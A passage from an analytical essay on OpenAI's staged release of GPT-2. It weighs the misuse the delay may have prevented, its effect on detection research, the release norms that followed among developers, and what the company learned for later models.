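
The replica changes the estimate mainly by shortening the period it covers. In the invented example, the last three months contributed 0.6 of the 6.6 incidents. For the real GPT-2, the share was probably even smaller, because the large version was also public by then.

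It also shows who the delay kept out during the first six months. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that many interested parties could have replicated it as they did. That is true of companies, universities and governments, but less true of a spammer, for whom $50,000 and several weeks of work is a lot to spend on a tool that might not make money. The delay could still have stopped people in the lower tiers without stopping those in the top one.

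By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a copy of the full model. The six months of protection therefore depended on other groups' restraint as well as on the difficulty of replication, and OpenAI could not have counted on that restraint in February. If one of those groups had published in March, the same decision would have prevented far less harm.

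The students' training text has lasted longer than their model. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) describes a surge of interest in the text four years later, when chatbots became popular.

### Whether withholding slowed the defenders

Gokaslan, Cohen and their colleagues presented their release as a demonstration that withholding was futile. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for recognizing text from other language models. On this view, OpenAI was keeping its model from people trying to build defences, while anyone determined to misuse it could make their own copy.

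The point about detection comes from Zellers and his colleagues, who built Grover. They found that their largest model could identify text from Grover models with 92% accuracy, and concluded that developers should release large text generators so that others could use them for defence. This reasoning is plausible, since a model that learns to write in a certain way also learns a lot about what such writing looks like.

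Solaiman and colleagues replied that release brings benefits of this kind but also enables misuse, and that defences can be breached. Their own experiments support a stronger reply. They built detectors from GPT-2 and from RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The RoBERTa detectors were consistently more accurate than GPT-2 detectors of similar size. If this holds generally, a defender doesn't need the generator to build a good detector.

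Defenders need examples of a model's output to build good detectors. Detectors trained on text from small versions of GPT-2 did worse on text from larger ones. OpenAI had dealt with this in May by publishing samples from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding. This was probably the most useful thing it did for defenders during the delay, and it helped spammers very little.

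Samples were not enough for every purpose. Researchers need a model's weights to fine-tune it and test how well detectors cope with the result. OpenAI's partners could do this with the larger versions, but everyone else had only the smaller ones. So withholding probably slowed some defensive research, at least until August. OpenAI partly conceded this in November, when it gave help with detection as a reason for publishing the full model. Nobody has measured how much the lost research would have achieved, but there was so little misuse to defend against in 2019 that the immediate harm from losing it was probably small.

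### Why "no harm followed" proves little

Nothing bad happens when caution succeeds, or when it was never needed. There would have been no wave of spam if withholding GPT-2 prevented one, or if nobody had ever wanted to use it for spam. So the absence of harm, which people who regard the delay as foolish usually point to, doesn't show that the delay was needless.

The absence of observed harm is still some evidence, because OpenAI released the smaller versions of the model. In the invented example, half the misuse would have happened anyway. Over nine months, that comes to 6 incidents before the replica and 5.4 after it, a total of 11.4. An investigator who could see every incident and found none would have good reason to think that the assumed base rate was far too high. If the investigator could see only one incident in ten, they would expect to find about one, and would find none about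 a third of the time by chance. The strength of OpenAI's evidence therefore depends on how much misuse its monitoring could detect and on whether the smaller versions were good enough for anyone to want to misuse them. If they were useless to spammers, finding no spam would show nothing about the full model.

The period after November 2019 is more informative, because anyone could then download the full model. No wave of misuse followed that release either. The more likely explanation is that the model was of little use to most spammers and propagandists, who already had cheap ways of producing text. Nine months of warnings and research may instead have prepared people, but this is less likely, since websites had no reliable detector and few people can have changed how they read the news because of GPT-2. The harm avoided was therefore probably small, and nearly all of it must have been avoided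 in the first six months.

This conclusion concerns what the delay achieved, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI decided well in February. Psychologists have shown that people find the two hard to keep apart. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 University of Pennsylvania students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a doctor chooses heart surgery for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some descriptions differed only in whether the patient recovered or died. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

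Students gave the doctor's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The effect might have been larger if each student had seen only one version, since many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Twenty students is a very small sample, but a larger study replicated the result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after success, which is a large effect in psychology. Outcomes still shifted the ratings of people who said outcomes should not count, by about 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is less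 precise.

The same bias could have worked in OpenAI's favour. Suppose that in June 2019 a fraud ring had used the medium version of GPT-2 to cheat pensioners out of their savings. Many people who now find the delay ridiculous would probably call it far-sighted and ask why OpenAI had released the medium version at all. But the information available in February would have been the same.

The students knew that the risk of death from the surgery was 8%, so a death taught them nothing about the odds. OpenAI had no such figure for GPT-2. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can properly change what people believe about the probabilities in similar decisions later. The lack of apparent misuse after GPT-2's full release is a good reason to expect less misuse from the next text generator of similar ability, but not to criticize a decision made before anyone had seen that outcome. It is also weak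 evidence about a much more capable model, since people may have ignored GPT-2 because it wrote so badly.

### What later misuse says about the forecast

Some of the people who issued the warning have since accepted that they got the timing wrong. Jack Clark led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to the AI company Anthropic. Five years after the episode, in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), an issue of his newsletter, he writes with some irony of "wild-eyed technologists" who used GPT-2 to make "very confident claims" about the future. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compares forecasting AI to trading on financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when.

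By 2026, criminals were doing much of what OpenAI had described. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but notes that there is little systematic data on how common or serious it is. It describes the use of AI to manipulate people's opinions as real but not yet widespread. The evidence is therefore better for fraud than for influence operations, the organized disinformation campaigns that featured heavily in the discussion of GPT-2. Spam is harder to assess because counting machine-written messages requires a detector, and detectors raise false alarms.

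This supports the general forecast that people would use language models to deceive others. It doesn't support the timing, since OpenAI cited the danger as a reason to withhold a model in 2019, and the misuse came later, with far stronger systems. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Fraudsters can now use models to hold fluent conversations with victims in almost any language, but they would have had to throw away most of what GPT-2 wrote.

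By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had made a more careful forecast. They observed that getting consistently convincing messages out of a language model was still difficult without substantial human supervision. They expected the threat to grow when somebody built an interface that unskilled people could use, and said that it was hard to predict when this would happen. Their forecast has held up much better than the February announcement, and it suggests that ease of use is worth watching alongside the quality of the text.

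None of the later misuse counts as harm that OpenAI avoided by withholding GPT-2. The delay ended in November 2019, and models of that quality soon became available to almost anyone. By 2024, according to Willison, training one from scratch cost about 20 dollars. If OpenAI's caution in 2019 reduced fraud in 2026 at all, it did so by changing how developers handled later, stronger models.

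## Judging by the norms that followed

Developers announce the models they publish and often explain why they withhold others, so there is a public record of what other groups did after GPT-2. That record is hard to interpret because a company may withhold a model for fear of misuse, for fear of bad press, or to sell access. Only some of these motives suggest that OpenAI changed anyone's idea of how researchers should behave.

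### How to recognize a norm

Political scientists face a similar problem when they ask why countries accept rules about war or voting. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor. A norm differs from a habit because people think they ought to follow it. Researchers can't observe that belief directly, but they can infer it when people criticize violations of the norm or try to justify their own. In the 1990s, for example, the United States argued that it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence that American officials recognized the emerging norm against mines, since otherwise they would have had no need to justify using them.

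On this account, new norms spread in three stages. During emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" with strong views about how their community should behave try to persuade others, usually from within an organization. If they persuade enough important actors, the norm reaches a tipping point, though many norms never do. A cascade then begins, in which others adopt the norm largely to conform or to look respectable. In the last stage, internalization, people follow the norm without thinking about it. For example, twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage by about 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years.

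Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. That figure may not hold for AI laboratories, but their point that some states matter more than others does. A ban on land mines gains much more when a producer such as France or Britain joins than when a country that neither makes nor uses them does. Likewise, a norm of withholding text generators protects nobody unless the groups able to build comparable ones follow it.

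If OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-2 set a norm, other developers should have adopted the practice, cited it as a precedent, kept to it when it was to their disadvantage, and criticized those who broke it. Adoption alone is weak evidence because developers could have many other motives for it. Restraint that loses a developer money or prestige is stronger evidence because other motives are much less likely to explain it.

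OpenAI also did two things with GPT-2 that other developers could copy. It publicly asked who might misuse the model before publishing it, and it held back the larger versions. A developer can do the first without the second, and people who disagree about whether GPT-2 set a norm are often judging by different practices.

### The developers who followed in 2019

In August 2019, OpenAI reported that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible". It said Hugging Face and the team behind Grover had explicitly adopted similar staged releases, and its timeline of the year listed other groups that had withheld something.

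| Developer | What it did in 2019 | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Withheld the largest Grover models from May to September, but gave them to researchers who asked | To avoid offending colleagues |
| Hugging Face | Withheld its larger copy of GPT-2 until OpenAI published the original | Fairness to OpenAI |
| AI21 Labs | Released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator | Respect for colleagues who were worried |
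| NVIDIA | Published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model, but not the weights | To avoid bad press, according to Cameron of OpenAI |
| Salesforce | Published a 1.6-billion-parameter model after consulting outsiders | To help research, including research on defences |

The first four rows are respectable evidence of adoption, and some of these developers cited the precedent. Hugging Face wrote in May that it was "aligning ourselves with OpenAI". AI21, an Israeli company, said it was following OpenAI's lead for the time being, although it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. A developer that believes its model is dangerous may hold it back only to prevent harm. AI21 doubted the danger and held back anyway, which is better evidence of a norm because it was deferring to what others expected. The case of Zellers, who led the Grover project and did not think his model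 dangerous, is similar.

But these developers sacrificed little by holding back. None is known to have given up a product or a lead over rivals. Hugging Face assumed that OpenAI would publish soon. The Grover team published its training code straight away and gave the largest model to researchers who emailed, after Zellers had looked up their names on Google. By September the team had released everything, pointing out that similar models were already public.

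Grover also shows how unclear the practice was. The team withheld the models that were the same size as OpenAI's unreleased versions of GPT-2. But Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, so Shevlane suggests that size may have been the wrong thing to match. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that formal rules help a norm spread partly because they specify what counts as breaking it. In 2019 nobody had settled which abilities should make a developer pause before releasing a model.

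It would have been difficult to settle whether GPT-2 was dangerously new, because machine learning advances in small steps and few models clearly cross a line. One researcher pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a test of predicting Wikipedia text by only 0.8 points, and added, "So it's dangerous now." A laboratory that calls its model dangerously new is also claiming credit for the novelty. Many academics already thought companies took too much credit, and they read OpenAI's warning as another example.

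Some large companies also held models back in early 2020. Google trained a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters but did not release the weights, citing safety and bias. Microsoft did not release the weights of a 17-billion-parameter language model, and Cameron attributed this decision to worries about generated text. Shevlane could not interview the people responsible, so the link between GPT-2 and the decisions at NVIDIA and Microsoft depends largely on Cameron's account. As a senior employee of OpenAI, he may have been inclined to see OpenAI's influence in others' decisions.

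Cameron's explanation is still plausible. He said that OpenAI's warnings about misuse had "changed the press dynamics", so companies now expected awkward questions about a new text generator. Fear of embarrassment is a common way for norms to spread. It works best on companies with reputations to protect, which also have managers who can block a release and policy staff who consider the risks. Universities have much less control over what their researchers publish. The papers accepted in 2020 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, came from nearly 500 organizations, and 54% of the papers had only academic authors.

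### The developers who published anyway

OpenAI's report by Solaiman and colleagues mentions the Salesforce release at the end of a passage about other groups' caution, while Shevlane treats it as a defection. Each is right about one of the two practices. Salesforce did ask who might misuse its model, taking advice from outside members of its ethics council and from the Partnership on AI. But it did not hold the model back. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares language models to the tools that security researchers need to build defences, and the company's researchers argued that voluntary restraint by scientists was not an adequate way to govern misuse.

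The reasoning about land mines also applies to language models. Before GPT-2, a company that published a language model seldom had to defend doing so. Salesforce later defended its release at length and posted a list of harms it asked users not to cause, though it admitted the list had no legal force. This suggests that developers now felt they had to explain a release, but not that they had to delay it.

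The replica by two Brown University students was a clearer departure, and Google helped make it possible. The students and Connor Leahy, the German undergraduate, trained their models on free computing power from a Google programme for researchers. Leahy had almost given up because his machines lacked memory, but when he mentioned this in feedback to the programme's staff, they offered him a much larger system. He valued the computing he used at about $43,000.

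Within a few months, Google sponsored a copy of GPT-2 and withheld a chatbot of its own. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, thought that Google had a commercial reason to sponsor the copy. Large models were then easiest to train on Google's chips, and every published example encouraged companies to pay for them. NVIDIA, which sells rival chips, had a similar reason to publish its training code. Suppliers of computing power were critical to the norm, as land mine producers were to the land mine ban, but they therefore stood to gain from more replicas.

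Google's staff asked the students to release their model quietly. According to Gokaslan, they didn't want a news story about Google handing out "dangerous compute". This is one of the few signs in 2019 that anybody expected criticism for publishing. Openness was still the norm, and OpenAI was breaking it. Most of the criticism from researchers was about withholding models. Leahy thought most people who responded to his plan wanted him to publish, and others complained that journalists had been able to try GPT-2 before scientists.

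Breaking an old norm can help start a new one. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of suffragettes who broke windows and went on hunger strike to draw attention to their exclusion from politics, which people at the time considered outrageous. But if a new norm takes hold, people eventually start to criticize those who ignore it, and such criticism had barely begun by the end of 2019.

### Connor Leahy and EleutherAI

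Leahy's decision not to publish his replica is the clearest case of the precedent changing someone's behavior. He told Shevlane that he saw a small chance of GPT-2 becoming a case study in how AI researchers set norms, and he did not want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break one. He described the existing rule as "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and he wanted researchers who were unsure about a model to be able to take their time without ridicule.

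Leahy had no employer or conference to answer to, so only persuasion could get him to follow the norm, and that took two separate calls. He believed that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same work if given the computing power, and OpenAI could not have called them all. His restraint was a sacrifice, since he had spent about 200 hours on the project and had attracted a good deal of attention, but others lost very little by it because his model was much weaker than GPT-2.

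In 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed to build and publish large language models. The following year it released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters, four times as many as GPT-2. This appears to have been only a partial reversal. *Navigating the Open-Source AI Landscape* reports that EleutherAI published particular models for stated reasons, avoided releasing any that would push the limits of what AI could do, and kept some discoveries to itself. Its co-founders later started Conjecture, a company that adopted a stricter policy against leaking information that might speed up the arrival of AGI.

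Leahy and his colleagues considered harm before they published. But they worried mainly about advancing the state of the art, whereas OpenAI had worried in 2019 about making an existing ability available to more people. By OpenAI's original reasoning, EleutherAI should have delayed releasing its models.

### Researchers' opinions and the field's institutions

A norm also needs support among people who have no model to release. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers with papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, before OpenAI published the full GPT-2.

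The researchers asked whether machine learning institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm, which they described as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Of all respondents, about 59% agreed, including 20% who agreed strongly. This is clear support for discussing the ethics before publishing, but not for withholding work, since an institution could hold the discussion and still publish everything.

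On a more direct question about openness, about 84% of those asked thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. OpenAI's critics were therefore defending a duty that most of these researchers did not consider absolute, though most still wanted to encourage model sharing.

The survey can't show whether GPT-2 caused any of this, because nobody had asked researchers the same questions before February 2019. People who already knew about AI safety, or wanted more work on it, were more likely to favour review. Those who replied also tended to have less influential publication records than those who didn't, and were more likely to work at universities.

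The Partnership on AI, the non-profit that Salesforce consulted, tried to turn opinions into formal procedures. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing. The guests disagreed, but a Partnership staff member told Shevlane that one of them, a leader at a major company laboratory who had recently designed its review process, left keen to look into adding such a check.

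OpenAI and the Partnership began a joint project on publication norms that June. In November, Solaiman and colleagues cited Salesforce's review as an early trial. They also counted a contest in detecting faked videos, which Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had designed with help from a Partnership committee. The contest had little to do with when to withhold a model, so including it made the project look more widely adopted than it was. The Partnership published recommendations in 2021 but had no power to enforce them.

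Conferences have some power because researchers need accepted papers to get jobs and promotions. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to submit a statement about the possible effects of their work on society. It also rejected four papers on ethical grounds after taking advice from ethics reviewers. Four is a small number for one of the field's largest conferences, though every author had to submit a statement. But researchers often put their papers and models online around the time they submit them, and rejecting a paper does not remove its model. Zhang and colleagues discuss the NeurIPS rules alongside GPT-2 as recent changes in publication norms, but they don't claim that OpenAI's decision led to the rules.

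GPT-2's use in teaching is one small sign that the precedent lasted. OpenAI had hoped that GPT-2 would become a case study, and Santa Clara University's *Open Source AI* uses it as one. Students have to assess the ethics of OpenAI's decision to publish the full model in November. In 2018, it would have been odd to ask whether publishing a language model needed an ethical defence.

### Caution or commerce?

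In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API without releasing its weights, and other companies later sold their best models the same way. But a company that charges for access has good reason to withhold the weights of even a harmless model, since a rival with a copy could undercut it. The number of withheld models therefore isn't enough to show that a norm of caution took hold.

AI21 is a useful case because its reasons changed while its practice stayed much the same. In 2019 it held back a model out of deference to OpenAI. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* later reported that AI21 planned to offer an even larger model as a service and challenge OpenAI's market dominance. The company could have made that plan without any concern about misuse.

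A developer's response to comparable public models is a better test. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 a few months after others had published models like it. In 2022 Meta released OPT, a model the size of GPT-3, although researchers had to apply for the largest version. Google published the weights of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model soon afterwards, as the newsletter article *GPT-4chan* describes. OpenAI still did not publish GPT-3. If it had been withholding the weights only to prevent misuse, its reasons should have weakened as similar models spread. It may have had other safety reasons for monitoring its users, but protecting a product explains more simply why it treated GPT-3 differently from GPT-2. Meta and Google had both held back text generators in 2019 and 2020, so two of the most important early adopters of withholding were now publishing large models.

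Some critics think the norm OpenAI established was secrecy. *The Openness of AI*, from the investment firm Contrary Research, charges that companies close off their technology in the name of safety when their real motive is often competition. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on the decision to keep GPT-4 closed: "it's competitive out there". *GPT-4chan* objects to a few powerful companies deciding who may use such tools.

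The contrast between OpenAI's releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4 supports the critics. OpenAI gave its reasons at each stage of the GPT-2 release, but in 2023 it did not even disclose GPT-4's size. Withholding had become more common, while explanations for it had become rarer. A developer trying to set norms should want the opposite, since other developers can only copy reasoning that they can see.

A related danger is that managers who can use company review to hold back a dangerous model can also use it to block an embarrassing paper. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold off publishing a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not yet meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected it wanted to suppress the criticism. Gebru left the company over the dispute.

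Defenders of restricted access reply that publishing a model's weights does not guarantee real access to it. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk by the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report, notes that many people lack the computing resources to run the largest open models and may get more use out of a closed model on someone else's machines. This is a fair point about ordinary users, but a closed model does not help a researcher who needs to inspect or alter the weights.

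Others would let each company decide. Hugging Face, which waited for OpenAI in 2019, is now a leading advocate of open models and once held a celebration of them in San Francisco that drew more than 5,000 people. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face hosts 'Woodstock of AI'* quotes someone who admires open models but thought it "very reasonable" for companies to choose different policies. That may be sensible, but accepting every policy would mean having no norm about withholding models.

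The critics are probably right that commerce explains most of the closed models after 2020. But if so, they can't put much of the blame on GPT-2, because a company with a valuable product would have kept its weights private whether or not OpenAI had set an example in 2019. The spread of restricted access is then weak evidence that OpenAI taught others either caution or secrecy.

### Where the norm stands in late 2026

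Cameron's rough deadline for new norms fell in 2024. In July of that year, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, a far stronger model than GPT-2. Its report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describes tests of whether the model would help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons. Mistral, a French company, had launched its first model in September 2023 by posting a download link, and said the model had no moderation mechanism. Checking for dangers before release had become common among the largest developers but was still optional. Holding back strong models had not become a norm, since both companies published theirs.

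Much the same is true in 2026, with far more capable systems. Open-weight models now follow the best closed ones within months. In September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 58, on Artificial Analysis's index of combined benchmark results. SiliconANGLE reported the same month, in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, that China's Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for a model whose weights anyone can download. Xiaomi and its open-weight rivals are critical actors in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. As long as they publish their weights, a leading laboratory that withholds a model delays its spread by months, roughly as OpenAI did in 2019. Shevlane estimated that a malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months before a model similar to the full GPT-2 was available to download.

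Several leading laboratories now restrict who can use a new model at first. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the model went first to selected organizations and then, over the following days, to paying subscribers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cybersecurity abilities. Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, as Anthropic had with Claude Mythos Preview. Restricting access is better evidence of caution than keeping weights closed, because a company normally earns more by selling to everyone at once. A shortage of computing power could also explain a gradual release, but it would not explain a limit on one dangerous ability.

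A decision by Anthropic in February 2026 is evidence to the contrary. The company had pledged to pause developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy, effective on 24 February. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was about building models and OpenAI's precedent was about publishing them, but both were similar voluntary restraints, and Anthropic's was more demanding.

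There is a reasonable argument for the change. A company that pauses alone may lose its position without making anyone safer, just as withholding GPT-2 achieved little once others had published copies. But a company that is well ahead loses least by pausing, so a norm is tested when a company has more to lose. Anthropic removed its commitment in the circumstances where it had the most to lose by keeping it.

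Norms written into law may not depend on developers' goodwill. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report on those assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also places safety duties on the largest developers. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and allowing the European Commission to make them restrict or withdraw a model.

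For the largest companies, the first of OpenAI's two practices is becoming a legal requirement, and a developer that skips the assessment risks a fine as well as bad press. None of the three laws requires staged release, and their thresholds would exclude a pair of students with borrowed computers. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The spam and fake news that worried OpenAI in 2019 would fall well short of that. The existence of these laws also doesn't show that GPT-2 led to them, since lawmakers had much stronger systems to worry about by the time they acted.

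### The comparison with Asilomar

The best-known precedent for judging restraint by the rules it produced comes from biology. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace this moratorium with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into guidelines for the research it funded.

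The accidents that Berg's group feared did not happen, and the NIH later relaxed its guidelines, but many people regard the episode as a success because it left a working system of review. By that standard, OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 achieved much less. Berg's group asked a whole field to stop and then negotiated the terms for resuming, while OpenAI restrained only itself and hoped that others would follow. The biologists also had a funder that could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines, whereas Google, the sponsor with the most influence over people copying GPT-2, was supplying them with computers.

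Shevlane cites a criticism of Asilomar by the scholar Benjamin Hurlbut, who argues that the scientists treated safety as a technical matter inside the laboratory and so left little room for ecologists or for the public that an accident might affect. A norm can spread widely even if it leaves the decision to too narrow a group. Many machine learning researchers likewise thought the risks of GPT-2 were theirs to assess, by studying the model and building detectors. Robin, of OpenAI's policy team, disagreed, telling Shevlane that no one in the AI community had "a clue" how people might use such a model to topple governments in East Africa, while experts on disinformation did. OpenAI therefore included social scientists in its staged release, though it chose the partners itself and their research needed its staff's approval.

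## Judging by how it prepared organizations

If OpenAI handled later models better because it had practised on GPT-2, the staged release was useful even though it probably stopped little misuse and other developers mostly didn't keep to its example. This standard is the hardest for outsiders to apply, because they usually can't see what a company's staff learned from a release, and because people learn something from almost any experience.

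A useful rehearsal leaves evidence. It should produce written procedures, because staff leave and forget. It should also train people, because no document covers everything, and put them in touch with outsiders who can test a model or warn of trouble. It should set decision criteria, which matter most when managers want to launch a finished product, because a threshold the company set a year earlier is harder to argue with. These measures prepare the company only if it uses them when a stronger model comes.

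### What hospitals learn from emergency exercises

Hospitals also spend time and money practising for events that may never happen. Researchers can seldom check whether the practice helps, because major disasters are rare and unpredictable. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, studied a real attack that came within about two months after two exercises.

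In March 2017, health services in Manchester tried out a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. The first exercise, Elsa, was a one-day discussion for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to an imaginary bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Another 116 needed hospital treatment, and the health services used the new plan that night.

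The researchers surveyed health staff online later in the year and interviewed 21 of them. Of the 86 people who completed the survey, 79 had responded to the Arena bombing, and 36 had taken part in a recent exercise. Those 36 rated their training 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the others. But they rated their performance about the same as the others did (4.06 against 3.94) and were no clearer about their roles. Of 18 such comparisons, only the one on training showed a clear difference.

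When asked directly, 24 of the 28 people who had attended Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, but only 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa said the same. In the interviews, one person said they had learned to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries, and others said they had discovered a problem with supplying blood and fixed it before the bombing.

Skryabina and colleagues are too generous in calling this strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. The staff were judging themselves, and those who valued the exercises may have been more likely to answer. Most of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which, according to one interviewee, had helped to test the plan. But the survey could also understate the benefit, because staff who had missed the exercises worked beside colleagues who knew what to do.

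Two smaller studies measured more definite outcomes. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* describes four Swiss pharmacies that each ran two exercises at least four months apart. The pharmacies completed 69% of the actions that assessors expected in the first exercise and 84% in the second. The time they took to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5, and three of the four wrote disaster plans after the first exercise. The pharmacies improved, but they were tested only in exercises, and the study had no comparison group. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 trainee doctors became more confident after a two-hour session but did no better on a knowledge test.

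So a company's confidence that it learned from GPT-2 isn't good evidence that it did. The hospital research also suggests that practice helps most when it is realistic, recent and based on the plan people will actually use. One Manchester responder doubted whether the response would have gone as well six months after the exercise. OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 more than six years before its most serious tests in 2026, so anything useful from that release had to survive in documents, software or later practice.

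### What OpenAI had to show for GPT-2

By November 2019, OpenAI had formed four research partnerships and written a template for future ones. Cornell was working on credibility and Middlebury on extremist text. The University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", inputs designed to reveal a model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether detectors could still identify GPT-2's output after someone had fine-tuned the model on a particular subject.

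The template agreement, as summarized by Solaiman and colleagues, required partners to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. This was a sensible attempt to keep dangerous details from being published without letting the company suppress criticism, although OpenAI still judged what counted as a safety problem. The agreement also made the partner's liability unlimited and OpenAI's very limited, which might deter universities with cautious lawyers.

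OpenAI had also sorted potential misusers into three tiers and developed a routine for monitoring them. It published a model card, a short document describing a model's faults and suitable uses. To find GPT-2's biases, staff gave it the same opening words at least 100 times and sorted the continuations. These usually described "the criminal", for example, as a man.

Solaiman and colleagues recommended that developers build frameworks for weighing the harms and benefits of publication, make it easier for outsiders to help analyse risks, and set up channels for laboratories to talk to each other before they publish.

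In these recommendations, OpenAI also reported that it had struggled to weigh harms against benefits before each release. Every partnership had needed detailed negotiation, and the company concluded that no standard approach to sharing models was possible, though it did publish a template for sharing them. It suggested that a future system could vet researchers once and then give them several models on the same terms, as some genomics databases do.

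OpenAI was also largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with their replications, though it did talk to several that had succeeded. It explained in August 2019 that such conversations required speaking candidly about proprietary systems, and that it often wasn't clear whom to contact. This was a serious gap, because a developer deciding how long to withhold a model needs to know when someone else will publish a similar one.

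Finding such problems on a weak model is a good use of a rehearsal. But OpenAI finished it with only a list of considerations, such as ease of use and signs of misuse, and no firm rule for how much of any of them should stop a release.

### What carried over to later models

Some of this work clearly resembles OpenAI's later practices. Those practices may have developed from the work on GPT-2, or OpenAI may have adopted them for other reasons.

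| GPT-2 in 2019 | Later counterpart | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Staged release of CLIP, 2021 | Documented: a member of the policy team gave Shevlane the same reasons for both |
| Restricted access for partners | GPT-3 API, 2020 | Partly documented: OpenAI describes it as the next answer to the same question |
| Monitoring of forums | Detection of abuse by API users | Resemblance |
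| Model card | System cards | Resemblance |
| Recommendation to build decision frameworks | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Resemblance, though OpenAI tells both as part of one history |
| Template agreement | No known reuse | None |

OpenAI's API is the best example of early caution preparing an organization. In its 2024 submission to the US government, OpenAI recalled that with GPT-3 it "again faced the question" of how to release a model, and it quoted the reasons it had given in 2020 for choosing an API. Selling access would pay for research, and the company could respond to misuse, whereas nobody could adjust access to an open-source model that turned out to be harmful. Staff had already encountered this difference when they chose between sharing a copy of GPT-2 with partners and giving them access through an interface.

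An API also avoided the slow negotiations, since customers could accept standard terms while OpenAI kept the model. It improved monitoring too, because OpenAI could look for abuse on its own service, whereas in 2019 it had to guess at misuse from what strangers wrote on forums. The API thus solved problems that OpenAI had met with GPT-2, but the company can't take all the credit for learning from them, because it also had a commercial motive to offer an API.

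System cards are weaker evidence that the staged release prepared organizations. OpenAI publishes them with its major models to describe tests, faults and safeguards, and they look like much longer versions of GPT-2's model card. But Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues, several at Google, had proposed model cards before OpenAI used one. OpenAI would probably have adopted something similar without the staged release.

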